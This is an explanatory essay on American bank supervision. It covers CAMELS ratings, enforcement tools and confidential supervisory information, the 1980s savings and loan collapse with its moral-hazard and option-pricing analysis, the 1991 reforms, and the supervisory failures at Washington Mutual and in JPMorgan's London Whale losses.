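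A problem that an examiner spots on the first day could take three months to reach the board in writing. For urgent matters, the manual allows faster examinations, with three to five examiners and an email instead of the formal letter.

Examiners also ask several banks the same question at once, in what they call a horizontal review. Either one team visits every bank in turn, or separate teams work from the same list of objectives. Suppose seven banks assume that their big corporate depositors would withdraw 40% of their money in a panic, and an eighth assumes 10%. An examiner who saw only the eighth bank might find its explanation convincing. The comparison gives examiners a reason to question that bank more closely, though its customers may really be more loyal. In 2014, the best-known horizontal review was an annual review of capital plans at 31 firms, and the Federal Reserve could restrict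 a firm's dividends if it objected to the plan. Since 2026 the Federal Reserve has moved toward reviewing smaller groups of similar banks.

Examiners judge a large bank's capital and liquidity for themselves, but much of their work is checking whether the bank has good ways of finding and limiting its own risks. They do not try to run the bank or second-guess every loan. Around twenty examiners oversee a company that employs tens or hundreds of thousands of people, so they have little choice but to work this way. The quality of supervision therefore depends partly on the bank's own risk managers and auditors, who produce most of what the examiners read.

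### The rating

At the end of the cycle, the OCC's examiners turn all this into a CAMELS rating for the national bank in the example. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5. The overall score is a judgment and need not equal the average of the six. A bank with plenty of capital and healthy profits can still get a 3 overall if examiners think its managers don't understand the risks they are taking. On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026), a council of the banking agencies, completed the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The revision keeps the six components but ties them more closely to financial condition.

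The Federal Reserve rates the parent company on a different scale. It grades capital, liquidity, and governance and controls separately, from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2", and gives no overall score. The dedicated team proposes the grades, and officials review the grades of all the largest firms at about the same time to keep them consistent. Under the 2025 manual, only examinations and horizontal reviews count toward the grades. The team spends much of its time on monitoring, which helps it decide what to examine.

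A poor grade can stop a bank from growing. Since 1999, a holding company that wants to own both a commercial bank and an investment bank has needed its insured banks to be "well managed", which the law defines as an overall CAMELS rating of 1 or 2 or its equivalent. Since the 2008 crisis, the parent has had to be well managed too. Until a revision took effect in January 2026, the parent lost that status if it received a deficient grade in any one of the three areas. The company then could not make most acquisitions or enter most new businesses, and could expect an enforcement action, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

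This gives examiners a lot of discretion in an industry that already has detailed rules. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains why both exist by comparing banks with factories. An environmental agency can measure the smoke from a factory's chimney, but nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing, so regulators couldn't enforce a rule that limited it to 1%. Instead, they write rules about things they can measure, such as capital, and hope that these track the risk. Examiners are there to notice when a bank complies with every rule but still becomes more dangerous, which can happen because outsiders can't see how carefully it lends and because it can expand a risky business quickly.

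However, Congress has never specified how safe a bank should be, and Tarullo complains that the agencies haven't either. So examiners have no agreed standard for when a legal but risky practice has gone too far. This makes it easy for a bank to see an examiner's demand as excessive, and for a bank failure to look like a failure of supervision in hindsight.

### Steps of pressure

Examiners who find a weakness have a range of responses, and they can start at any point on it.

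| Step | What it does | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Notes a weakness too small for a finding | No |
| Supervisory finding | Tells the bank to correct a weakness within a reasonable time | No |
| Urgent finding | Tells the bank to begin correcting it immediately | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Records an agreement on several weaknesses, often with limits on the bank until it corrects them | No |
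| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Binds the bank legally | Usually |
| Fine | Penalizes the bank or an individual | Usually |
| Removal | Bars a person from working at insured banks | Usually |
| Termination of insurance | Ends coverage of new deposits | Yes |

Examiners oversee a large bank mainly through supervisory findings, formally called "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones to its largest firms. It also issued about 20 of the more serious confidential actions and 20 formal actions, so findings made up 97% of the total.

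Examiners' findings take a long time to resolve. Ordinary findings closed by the end of that period had taken 1.4 years on average, and those still open had already lasted 1.7 years. A bank might need to replace a computer system, and examiners want to see that the new one keeps working before they close the matter. Examiners also cause some of the delay. In *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), the Federal Reserve's inspector general looked at findings from horizontal reviews of large banks below the top eight. In most cases, staff took several months to confirm a fix after receiving the bank's evidence.

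At the end of 2025, the eight largest banking groups had 121 open findings from the Federal Reserve, about 15 each. In late 2014, the New York Fed alone had about 710 open at a dozen firms, which included foreign banks and insurers. The two sets of firms are too different for an exact comparison, but the change in firms is unlikely to explain all of such a large fall. The Federal Reserve also now tells examiners to issue findings only for violations of law and for weaknesses that threaten the bank's safety or the country's financial stability. The other two agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, adopted their own narrower standards in August 2026, according to Sanneh (2026), *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*.

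Banks mostly comply with examiners' findings, even though these lack the legal force of an order, because ignoring a finding can lead to a worse rating or a formal order. Banks also need the agencies' permission for mergers and new branches. Tarullo points out that a bank with a merger pending often addresses examiners' concerns much faster, since delay could end the deal.

The formal powers come from 12 U.S.C. 1818, which at first provided only for terminating a bank's insurance. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies power to issue cease-and-desist orders and to remove bank officials, and in 1978 it added fines. Before adjustment for inflation, the fines run from $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation up to $1 million a day, or 1% of the bank's assets if that is less, for the worst conduct. To remove an officer, an agency has to show misconduct, harm to the bank or its depositors (or a gain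 to the officer), and either dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, so poor judgment alone is not enough.

As a final step, the FDIC can terminate a bank's insurance, but it must first notify the bank's main regulator, allow time for correction and offer a hearing. Deposits already in the bank stay insured for between six months and two years, so customers have time to leave. They surely would, so Tarullo treats revoking insurance as nearly the same as closing the bank. The threat is hard to believe against one of the eight largest groups, because the government insures banks to prevent panics and is not going to start one to punish poor record-keeping.

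### What stays secret

Everything listed above formal orders in the table is normally confidential supervisory information, as are ratings and examination reports. Under the agencies' rules, this information is government property, even when the only copy is in the bank's files. Records that the bank made for its own business still belong to the bank. A bank may show confidential supervisory information to directors and employees who need it and, under conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors. The bank needs permission to show it to almost anyone else, including investors or a company that wants to buy the bank. The agencies can share it with one another, and 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(8) exempts it from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

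The law also protects a bank's privileged documents when it shares them with examiners. Suppose a bank's lawyers write a memo warning that some of its loans may have broken the law. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps that memo out of court, but a company usually loses the privilege if it shows the document to an outsider, and most federal appeals courts have held that this applies even when the outsider is a government agency. A bank that showed the memo to its examiners could therefore be giving evidence to everyone who might sue it. In 2006 Congress added 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which lets a bank give a document to its banking supervisors and keep its privilege against everyone else. Lawyers still dispute whether examiners can force a bank to hand over privileged material, but the bank now has much less reason to refuse.

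One argument for secrecy is that if a newspaper story can start a run, an official announcement that a bank's rating has fallen from 2 to 4 certainly could, and it might ruin a bank that its examiners were about to repair. Beyhaghi and colleagues draw on a broader version of this argument, in which deposits can serve as money only if people don't have to think about the loans behind them. On this view, banks have to be somewhat opaque, and examiners must monitor them because depositors and investors can't.

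Because bank examinations are confidential, an investor can buy shares in a bank without knowing that examiners have demanded it fix urgent problems. Voters and most members of Congress can't tell whether an agency is too soft until a bank fails, or too harsh unless a bank complains. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, acknowledged that information about supervision is often limited because examiners rely on banks' confidential data and many of their own actions are confidential. Independent researchers also have limited access to this information, and much of the best evidence comes from economists employed by the agencies they study.

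Beyhaghi and colleagues, who all work in the Federal Reserve System, found that six public financial ratios explained about 68% of the variation in the Fed's ratings of holding companies. Adding many more public variables, including market prices, raised this only to 71%. The rest reflects private information and the examiners' own judgment. A well-informed investor could therefore guess many ratings fairly well, which weakens the case for keeping them secret when banks are healthy. The finding is much less reassuring about the unusual bank whose public figures look fine but whose internal files show problems.

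### What a rating costs the bank

A worse CAMELS rating raises the price of deposit insurance. The FDIC charges each bank an annual rate, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), on its assessment base, which is roughly its total assets minus its tangible equity. On an assessment base of $100 billion, 5 basis points costs $50 million a year and 15 costs $150 million. The schedule that took effect in January 2023 set rates for large banks between 5 and 32 basis points, before adjustments for certain kinds of funding. The FDIC designed it to apply until the deposit insurance fund reaches 2% of insured deposits. In mid-2026 the fund was still some way below that level.

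A large bank's place in that range depends on a score, in which CAMELS counts alongside measures of how well the bank could withstand losses and withdrawals. For scores between 30 and 90, the formula is:

rate = 5 + 27 × (1.4245 × (score / 100)³ − 0.0385)

Suppose a bank has a score of 50, with a 2 on every CAMELS component, and examiners downgrade all six components to 3. CAMELS makes up 30% of the main part of the score, and if nothing else changes, the total rises to 60. The bank's insurance rate rises from about 8.8 to 12.3 basis points, so on a $100 billion assessment base it pays an extra $35 million a year.

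American banks earned about 1.1% on their assets in 2025, so a bank of this size might make $1.1 billion. The downgrade would cost it $35 million, or about 3% of its profit. The bank's managers know that losing permission to buy a competitor or open a new line of business could easily cost more.

Ratings also affect a bank's terms for borrowing at the discount window. Banks with a CAMELS rating of 1, 2 or 3 and adequate capital can generally get primary credit, which lasts up to 90 days and comes with few questions. Banks rated 4 or 5 generally get only secondary credit, at a rate half a percentage point higher. On $10 billion borrowed for 30 days, the higher rate adds about $4 million, which is trivial for a bank during a run. The length of the loan matters far more. Secondary credit is usually overnight, so the bank has to ask again each day, and the Reserve Bank can ask how it plans to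 repay. If the bank's capital has fallen below the required minimum, 12 U.S.C. 347b generally limits its borrowing to 60 days in any 120-day period.

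## The savings and loan collapse of the 1980s

In the early 1980s the federal government kept insuring deposits at savings and loan associations (S&Ls) while it loosened their rules and let examinations weaken. S&Ls lent most of their deposits to home buyers. More than a thousand S&Ls failed, and taxpayers paid most of the cost.

### Why insured lenders gamble

Suppose a lender has assets of 100, insured deposits of 95 and capital of 5. Its managers find a project that will leave the assets at either 115 or 80, with equal chance. The average is 97.5, so the project destroys value, but the owners should still want it. If it succeeds, they keep 20 after repaying depositors. If it fails, they lose only their 5, because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts, and the insurer pays the missing 15. The owners' expected stake rises from 5 to 10, while the insurer expects to lose 7.5. Insured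 depositors have no reason to object. This is the moral hazard that Diamond and Dybvig warned about.

How attractive the gamble is depends on how much the owners have to lose. In each row below, the lender has assets of 100 and considers the same project.

| Deposits | Owners' stake now | Owners' expected stake after the gamble | Insurer's loss if it closes the lender now | Insurer's expected loss after the gamble |
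|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 105 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

Owners with 20 at stake would refuse the gamble. The owners of the insolvent lender in the last row have nothing left to lose, so they have reason to take almost any gamble that might save them, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Here it more than doubles the insurer's expected loss, so an insurer takes a large risk when it delays closing an insolvent lender.

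Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated the guarantee as a put option, a contract that lets its holder sell something at a fixed price. When a bank fails, the insurer in effect buys assets worth *V* for the *D* owed to depositors. It therefore pays max(0, *D* − *V*), which in the first example is either 0 or 15. (Anyone else with capped losses holds a similar option, including an AI lab whose liability the law limits.)

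Merton could then price the guarantee with the standard formula for stock options. *Contingent Claim Analysis of Risk-Based Capital Standards for Banks* (1992), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, uses a version in which the option expires when supervisors next have a chance to declare the bank insolvent:

cost = *D* × N(*x*) − *V* × N(*x* − σ√*T*), where *x* = (ln(*D*/*V*) + σ²*T*/2) / (σ√*T*)

Here *D* is the present value of the deposits, σ is the yearly volatility of the bank's assets, *T* is the number of years until supervisors check, and N is the cumulative normal distribution. For a bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 95, the guarantee costs:

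| Yearly volatility | Check after one year | Check after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| 10% | 1.89 | 4.52 |

Doubling the volatility makes a one-year guarantee almost five times as expensive, and waiting three years instead of one to examine the safer bank nearly quadruples the cost of its guarantee. Examiners can reduce the cost by restraining risk and checking more often. But the formula assumes that supervisors know what the assets are worth and close an insolvent bank at once, and in the 1980s S&L regulators often did neither.

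### The interest-rate squeeze

S&Ls funded long-term, fixed-rate mortgages with savings that customers could soon move elsewhere. When interest rates soared around 1980, S&Ls had to pay savers more while still collecting the old rates from home buyers. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8%, which might have been worth only $80,000 at the new rates even if the borrower never missed a payment.

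The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which leaves out assets that exist only in the accounts, fell from 5.3% of assets in 1980 to 0.5% in 1982. By then 415 S&Ls with $220 billion in assets were insolvent on this measure. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion.

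Many officials believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear once interest rates came down. They were partly right, since rates fell sharply and many traditional S&Ls were profitable again in 1983. But S&Ls with no tangible capital still controlled 35% of the industry's assets, and the government allowed them to grow along with the rest of the industry.

### New powers and imaginary capital

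The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated S&Ls and ran the FSLIC, cut the minimum capital S&Ls had to hold from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. New S&Ls could start with even less. Someone who put in $2 million could have an S&L with $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

The Bank Board also let S&Ls report capital they didn't have. If a healthy S&L took over a failing one with assets worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000, it could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From 1982 it could write this off over up to 40 years, while booking the expected recovery in the mortgages' value as income over about ten years. Taking over an insolvent lender could therefore make an S&L look more profitable for years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's official capital. The Bank Board based its enforcement on official capital, so these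 rules also made it harder to act against S&Ls that were really insolvent.

Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980 and began removing the ceilings on interest paid to depositors. It also let federally chartered S&Ls lend to property developers, and in 1982 it allowed them to lend a project's full appraised value. Some states had looser rules, and California let its S&Ls invest without limit in real estate. The Bank Board dropped a rule requiring at least 400 shareholders, which allowed one person to own an S&L, and the buyers included dentists and property developers.

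Development loans could produce profits before anyone had built anything. A developer who needed $1 million for two years might owe $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The S&L would lend $1.28 million and use the extra $280,000 to pay itself the interest and fee. It could count the fee as income immediately, and a fast-growing S&L could use income from new loans to hide old ones going bad. S&Ls also bought casinos and windmill farms, but the FDIC considers development loans and the mortgages on the same properties the most likely main cause of the failures after 1982.

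Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, then failed in March 1984. Over 90% of its funding came from large certificates of deposit, on which it and other Texas S&Ls paid about one percentage point more than banks did. By 1987, even sound Texas banks had to pay an estimated half a point extra to keep their depositors, who could earn more at an insolvent S&L with the same federal protection.

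### Weak examiners and political pressure

S&L examiners had less authority than bank examiners. They worked for the Bank Board in Washington, while the supervisors who could act on their reports worked for twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which the S&Ls owned. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, trace this division to lobbying by the industry, which blamed many failures in the Great Depression on examiners' excessive discretion. The examiners mostly checked whether an S&L had followed the rules. Until 1987 they could not formally classify a loan as doubtful or make an S&L promptly set aside money for expected losses.

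The average S&L examiner earned $24,775 in 1984, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and S&Ls regularly hired away experienced examiners. Supervisors sometimes received examination reports months late. The Bank Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it settled for weak agreements and avoided cases that an S&L might contest. These weaknesses had mattered less when S&Ls did little but lend to home buyers and house prices kept rising.

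The Reagan administration opposed spending cash to close insolvent S&Ls and didn't want to alarm the public by closing many at once. The White House budget office also controlled the Bank Board's staffing, although S&Ls rather than taxpayers paid for it. When the Board tried to crack down on the fastest-growing S&Ls in 1984, the industry, the administration and important members of Congress bitterly opposed it. The industry then fought attempts to put more money into the FSLIC in 1986 and 1987. This also kept insolvent S&Ls open, because the FSLIC couldn't pay off their depositors without money.

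The FDIC faced a similar problem at the mutual savings banks it insured, and it also let some of them operate with little capital. Those failures cost far less than the savings and loan failures. The FDIC attributes the difference to its money and its willingness to restrain the banks. It is judging its own work, but the national commission also pointed to limits on growth and less use of accounting tricks. Regulators may be able to leave weak lenders open without ruinous losses if someone stops those lenders from taking large risks.

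### The bill

The FSLIC was insolvent by the end of 1986. In 1989 Congress abolished it and the Bank Board, made the FDIC the insurer of S&Ls, and set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with the failed ones. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) counts 1,043 failures between 1986 and 1995, at institutions with combined assets of $519 billion. The cleanup cost $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry $29.1 billion.

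Some published estimates of the collapse's cost reached $500 billion. Estimates varied so much partly because some included decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut reject counting that interest. Someone who buys a $100,000 house with a 30-year loan at 10% will pay over $300,000 in all, but the house still cost $100,000.

The final bill was about six times the commission's estimate of what closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost. Delay and weak supervision explain only part of the difference, because a slump in oil and property in the Southwest ruined many commercial banks as well. This makes it hard to tell from the national totals how much damage weak supervision did.

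### The office that moved to Dallas

An office move in 1983 makes it possible to estimate the effect of supervision. The Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. It offered poor relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 S&Ls between them.

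Examinations per S&L fell by 28% in the district but held steady nationally. Many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day, down from several days before. Oversight stayed weak until early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. The visiting and local staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

In a 2018 study, Federal Reserve Board economists Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered S&Ls in this district with those elsewhere, which followed the same federal rules, before and after the move. If risky lending had risen by the same amount everywhere, the cause would probably have been national, so the study measured how much more it rose in the district that had lost its supervisors. Before the move, risky lending had followed similar trends in both groups.

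After the move, the share of assets in risky real estate rose on average by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Many S&Ls had less than 1% tangible capital, so modest losses on the extra loans could wipe them out. The district's S&Ls also grew 15% to 21% faster. They reported slightly more capital than their peers, but without the accounting tricks they had about one percentage point less. The extra risk-taking stopped when the outside supervisors arrived.

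Oil seems unlikely to explain the increase in risk-taking. S&Ls in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, and leaving out Texas barely changed the results. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, did not increase their risk-taking.

The failures that followed also cost more relative to the S&Ls' assets, by about 48 percentage points, or about 30 after adjusting for local and financial conditions. Failed S&Ls in the district had about three times the odds of having already fallen below the capital minimum a year before they closed. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute roughly 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the staff shortage, using a calculation they call naive. It applies the link between risky assets and failure in other districts to the extra risk in this one.

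The economist Manela (2018), who discussed the study at a conference, found its evidence on risk-taking convincing but its evidence on failures less so, because the analysis of failures did not compare changes before and after the move. He also suggested comparing federal S&Ls with state-chartered ones, or lenders in the same city, since some other shock could have hit the five-state area. He asked whether the study had measured the effect of supervision in general or only its effect on managers who were already "staring into the abyss".

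Kandrac and Schlusche found that S&Ls with less capital did not react more strongly to the loss of supervision. This counts against Manela's suggestion. It also fits a little awkwardly with the simple account of moral hazard, in which thinly capitalized owners have the most to gain from taking risks. One possible explanation is that reported capital was a poor guide to what owners had at stake. The study compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it doesn't measure how much a district with plenty of supervisors would gain from a few more.

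### The repair of 1991

Between 1979 and 1984 the FDIC and the OCC, which examined commercial banks, also cut their examination staffs by about a fifth each, partly because they expected computer analysis of banks' reports to replace many visits. According to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, the average time between examinations rose from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986, and reached 845 days for banks with the top rating. At the end of 1986, the FDIC had gone three years without examining 1,814 of the commercial banks it supervised. Over 1,600 FDIC-insured banks failed or needed FDIC money between 1980 and 1994, and the FDIC's own fund came close to insolvency.

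In 1991 Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which took away much of the regulators' freedom to wait. It brought in today's legal requirement for yearly on-site examinations. It also introduced prompt corrective action, under which regulators have to impose tougher measures as a bank's capital falls. The original rules used several measures of capital. The simplest was capital as a share of total assets:

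| Capital | Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalized | No added restrictions |
| 4% to 5% | Adequately capitalized | The bank needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| 3% to 4% | Undercapitalized | The bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and its growth faces limits |
| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalized | Regulators must do more, for example make it sell shares or merge |
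| 2% or less | Critically undercapitalized | Regulators must normally take it over within 90 days |

The last row shows the biggest change from the 1980s. Regulators are supposed to step in while the owners still have something to lose and the assets still cover the deposits. If the bank's accounts are accurate, the insurer should then lose little or nothing.

But the lender with capital of 5 in the earlier example would be well capitalized on this measure, and the gamble would still double its owners' expected stake. Prompt corrective action mainly limits how long regulators can wait after losses appear in the accounts. Examiners still have to notice the gamble before it fails and check that the reported capital is real.

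The 1991 law also required the FDIC to charge riskier banks more. Until then, all banks had paid the same rate, so careful banks subsidized reckless ones. By Merton's formula, a guarantee for the riskier bank in the earlier table should cost almost five times as much as one for the safer bank. Higher premiums make owners pay for some of their risk in advance, if the FDIC can detect it.

### Could private insurers do it better?

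Wallison (2024), in *A Proposal for Removing Government Agencies from Supervising or Insuring Banks*, argues that government supervision has failed too often to be worth reforming again. He first proposed a private replacement in 1990, in response to the S&L collapse. Private monitoring firms would bid to examine each bank, and syndicates of other banks would insure all its deposits for a fee. A bank with a weak monitor would pay more for insurance, and one that couldn't find both a monitor and an insurer would have to close. If a syndicate's losses passed a set share of its members' capital, every other bank would have to help.

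Wallison's best argument is that the Bank Board's officials lost none of their own money by waiting, whereas a syndicate's members would lose their capital. He also thinks the Federal Reserve has a conflict of interest, because it encourages lending when it cuts interest rates and then has to supervise the resulting loans. Indiana's nineteenth-century banks, which guaranteed one another's debts and supervised one another strictly, are a good precedent for his proposal.

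The main objection is that the insurers would be weak when the banks they insured were weak. At the end of 1982, the entire S&L industry had about $4 billion in tangible capital, while closing its insolvent members would have cost around $25 billion. No agreement among S&Ls to share losses could have covered that. Wallison's system would also draw on commercial banks, which had $2.26 trillion in capital in early 2023, but a sharp rise in interest rates can hurt all of them at once. A syndicate couldn't levy taxes in such a crisis, as Diamond and Dybvig's government guarantor can.

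Five states had their own insurance programs for S&Ls in 1980, covering 590 institutions outside the federal system. All five programs collapsed or shut down during the decade. They were much smaller and less diversified than the system Wallison has in mind, so their failure doesn't prove that his would fail.

Wallison could reply that private insurers would never have let S&Ls fund so many fixed-rate mortgages with short-term savings. *The Explicit Costs of Government Deposit Insurance* adds that private insurance should be compared with federal insurance as it actually works, including the losses. That comparison is reasonable, and it makes federal insurance look bad in the 1980s. But the FSLIC's insured depositors were repaid even after it ran out of money, because Congress could make taxpayers cover the shortfall. Under Wallison's plan, depositors would have depended on whatever capital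 the surviving banks had left.

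## Examiners inside the largest banks, and what studies say they change

Savings and loans around Dallas took more risk after most of their supervisors quit. The largest banks have whole teams of examiners, but those teams may fail to notice dangerous behavior or to act on it. Examiners noticed the risky business at Washington Mutual years before 2008 and at JPMorgan years before 2012, but did very little about it. Statistical studies, which mostly cover smaller banks, are much more encouraging.

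### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual had over $300 billion in assets and closed on September 25, 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Its main regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had taken over the S&Ls from the Bank Board in 1989. The OTS examined the bank extensively. According to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), OTS staff spent 17,825 hours on the examination that began in March 2003, and over 31,000 hours on each of the two that began in 2007.

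The examiners correctly identified the careless mortgage lending that would ruin the bank. Outside brokers and lenders supplied between 48% and 70% of its home loans from 2003 to 2007. These loans cost the bank $1,809 each to close, compared with $5,273 for a loan made by its own staff, but the bank had much less control over their quality. In 2003 its own reviewers found an error rate of 29% in these loans, compared with the bank's limit of 8%. By 2007 it had the equivalent of 14 full-time employees overseeing more than 34,000 brokers. Examiners complained about implausible incomes on loan applications, missing documents and exceptions to the bank's own rules. In 2005 they warned that the strong market might be hiding the risk.

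The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) sent Washington Mutual 545 findings between 2003 and 2008. Up to 2006, 18% of the most serious findings repeated earlier ones. The bank stopped marking repeats in its tracking system that year. Yet from 2001 to 2007 the OTS consistently gave the bank an overall CAMELS rating of 2, which means "fundamentally sound". The bank made almost $618 billion in home loans from 2005 to 2007, while OTS examiners kept making the same complaints.

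When the inspectors general asked why the bank's asset rating had stayed so high, examiners answered that the bank was making money and borrowers were repaying. Under the OTS's own guidance, recent profits were not enough to justify a high rating, but it is hard to mark down loans that are performing well. The bank also often delayed action by replacing the manager of a criticized business, then asking the OTS to let the new manager's plans take effect. The OTS relied largely on the bank's own database to track what the bank had fixed. When the inspectors general picked out 39 serious findings that looked unresolved, the agency could produce evidence that the bank had dealt with 16.

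The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* blamed both a culture of deference to the bank's managers and OTS supervisors who did not support their own examiners. Washington Mutual also supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's fee income. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, pointed to evidence that the OTS saw the relationship as "collaborative", according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. This looks like regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public, but capture probably isn't the whole explanation. The FDIC received nothing from Washington Mutual between 2003 and 2006, yet its examiners also saw the risk and didn't press the matter while the loans were performing.

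The OTS first took enforcement action over the bank's soundness in 2008, after losses had begun. It asked the board of directors for a resolution, which the bank's own regulatory relations officer drafted. Two OTS regional officials objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their director approved it. The OTS then sought a memorandum of understanding, and the bank asked it to drop a requirement that a consultant review the board's oversight. The OTS agreed, although its examiners had criticized the board for years. The OTS signed the memorandum on September 7, 18 days before the bank closed.

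Prompt corrective action, the main reform after the S&L collapse, never applied to Washington Mutual, because the bank counted as well capitalized until the day it closed. Most of its loan losses had not yet appeared in its accounts. Its depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

### An insurer that could not look

The FDIC had much more at stake than the OTS. It estimated that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund. JPMorgan bought the bank, so the fund lost nothing. One FDIC examiner watched the bank full-time, and the agency privately graded the bank's risk on a scale from A (lowest) to E.

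| Insurance period | FDIC's private grade | CAMELS rating | Premiums the bank paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to January 2004 | B | 2 | 0 |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | B/C | 2 | 0 |
| June to December 2007 | C | 2 | 0 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | $9.1 million |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | $42.2 million |

The FDIC's own grade for Washington Mutual did not affect the price of the bank's insurance, which depended mainly on the OTS's rating and the bank's reported capital. Until 2007 the FDIC could not charge the best-rated banks anything, because its fund had reached a limit set by Congress. After that, a one-time credit from Congress covered about three quarters of what the bank owed.

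The FDIC needed the OTS's permission to send in more examiners. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank posed a high risk, which it couldn't do without access to the bank. The inspectors general called this circular. The FDIC asked every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 the OTS let examiners in but kept them away from the subprime business (lending to people with poor credit) of an affiliate that later merged into the bank. In 2008 the FDIC wanted a rating of 4 and the OTS wanted a 3, and they settled on a 4 a week before the bank closed. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action on its own but decided against it because of the procedural steps required.

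The FDIC had its own money at risk and did watch the bank, but it couldn't freely inspect the loans or charge for the risk it saw. An insurer's incentive to be careful has little effect if another agency controls both its access and its prices. In 2010 the agencies rewrote their agreement to give the FDIC broader access, and Congress voted to abolish the OTS.

The inspectors general acknowledged that nobody can know whether earlier enforcement would have saved the bank, but they thought a formal order in 2006 or 2007 might have reduced the losses. That seems right, because much of the $618 billion in lending came in those years. However, an OTS director would have had to issue the order against a profitable bank during a housing boom.

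### The New York Fed's review of itself

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly inside the New York Fed. They described an organization that valued consensus so highly that warnings weakened as they moved up through management. Staff whose superiors had overruled them a few times stopped raising objections. Beim also found too much deference to the banks, and heard that examiners working inside them could start to see things the bank's way within weeks.

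Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they were disruptive, and protecting them when they did. The report relies on what people remembered soon after the crisis and doesn't compare the New York Fed with other agencies, so it can't show how much these habits contributed to the crisis. Some of the habits it describes also aren't capture, because a committee that waters down every warning will do so whether or not its members sympathize with the bank.

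### The London Whale

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 its London traders, including one nicknamed the London Whale, built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the position.

The New York Fed had identified risks in the office's trading about four years earlier. It planned a review in 2008 and a more focused examination in 2010 but carried out neither, according to CFO (2014). The Washington Examiner's *Inspector general* attributes this to a lack of resources. Such a shortage should have made the New York Fed more eager to alert the OCC, which examined JPMorgan's main bank, but it didn't do so. In 2011 the New York Fed also reorganized its team and lost much of its knowledge of the office, American Banker's *N.Y.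 Fed Botched JPMorgan London Whale Scrutiny* reported.

These findings come from the Federal Reserve's inspector general, in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014). At first the inspector general published only a four-page summary, because the full report contained confidential supervisory findings. The examiners had too few people and talked too little to the other agency, but nothing in the findings suggests that they were protecting JPMorgan. An examination in 2010 might not have prevented the loss, since the trading that caused it started over a year later.

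The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012. A 2013 Senate report, also from Levin's subcommittee, found that the bank's derivatives portfolio tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the amount of debt the contracts covered. The bank office that ran the portfolio broke its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. At the end of January, the bank adopted a new risk model that cut its main measure of that office's risk by about half.

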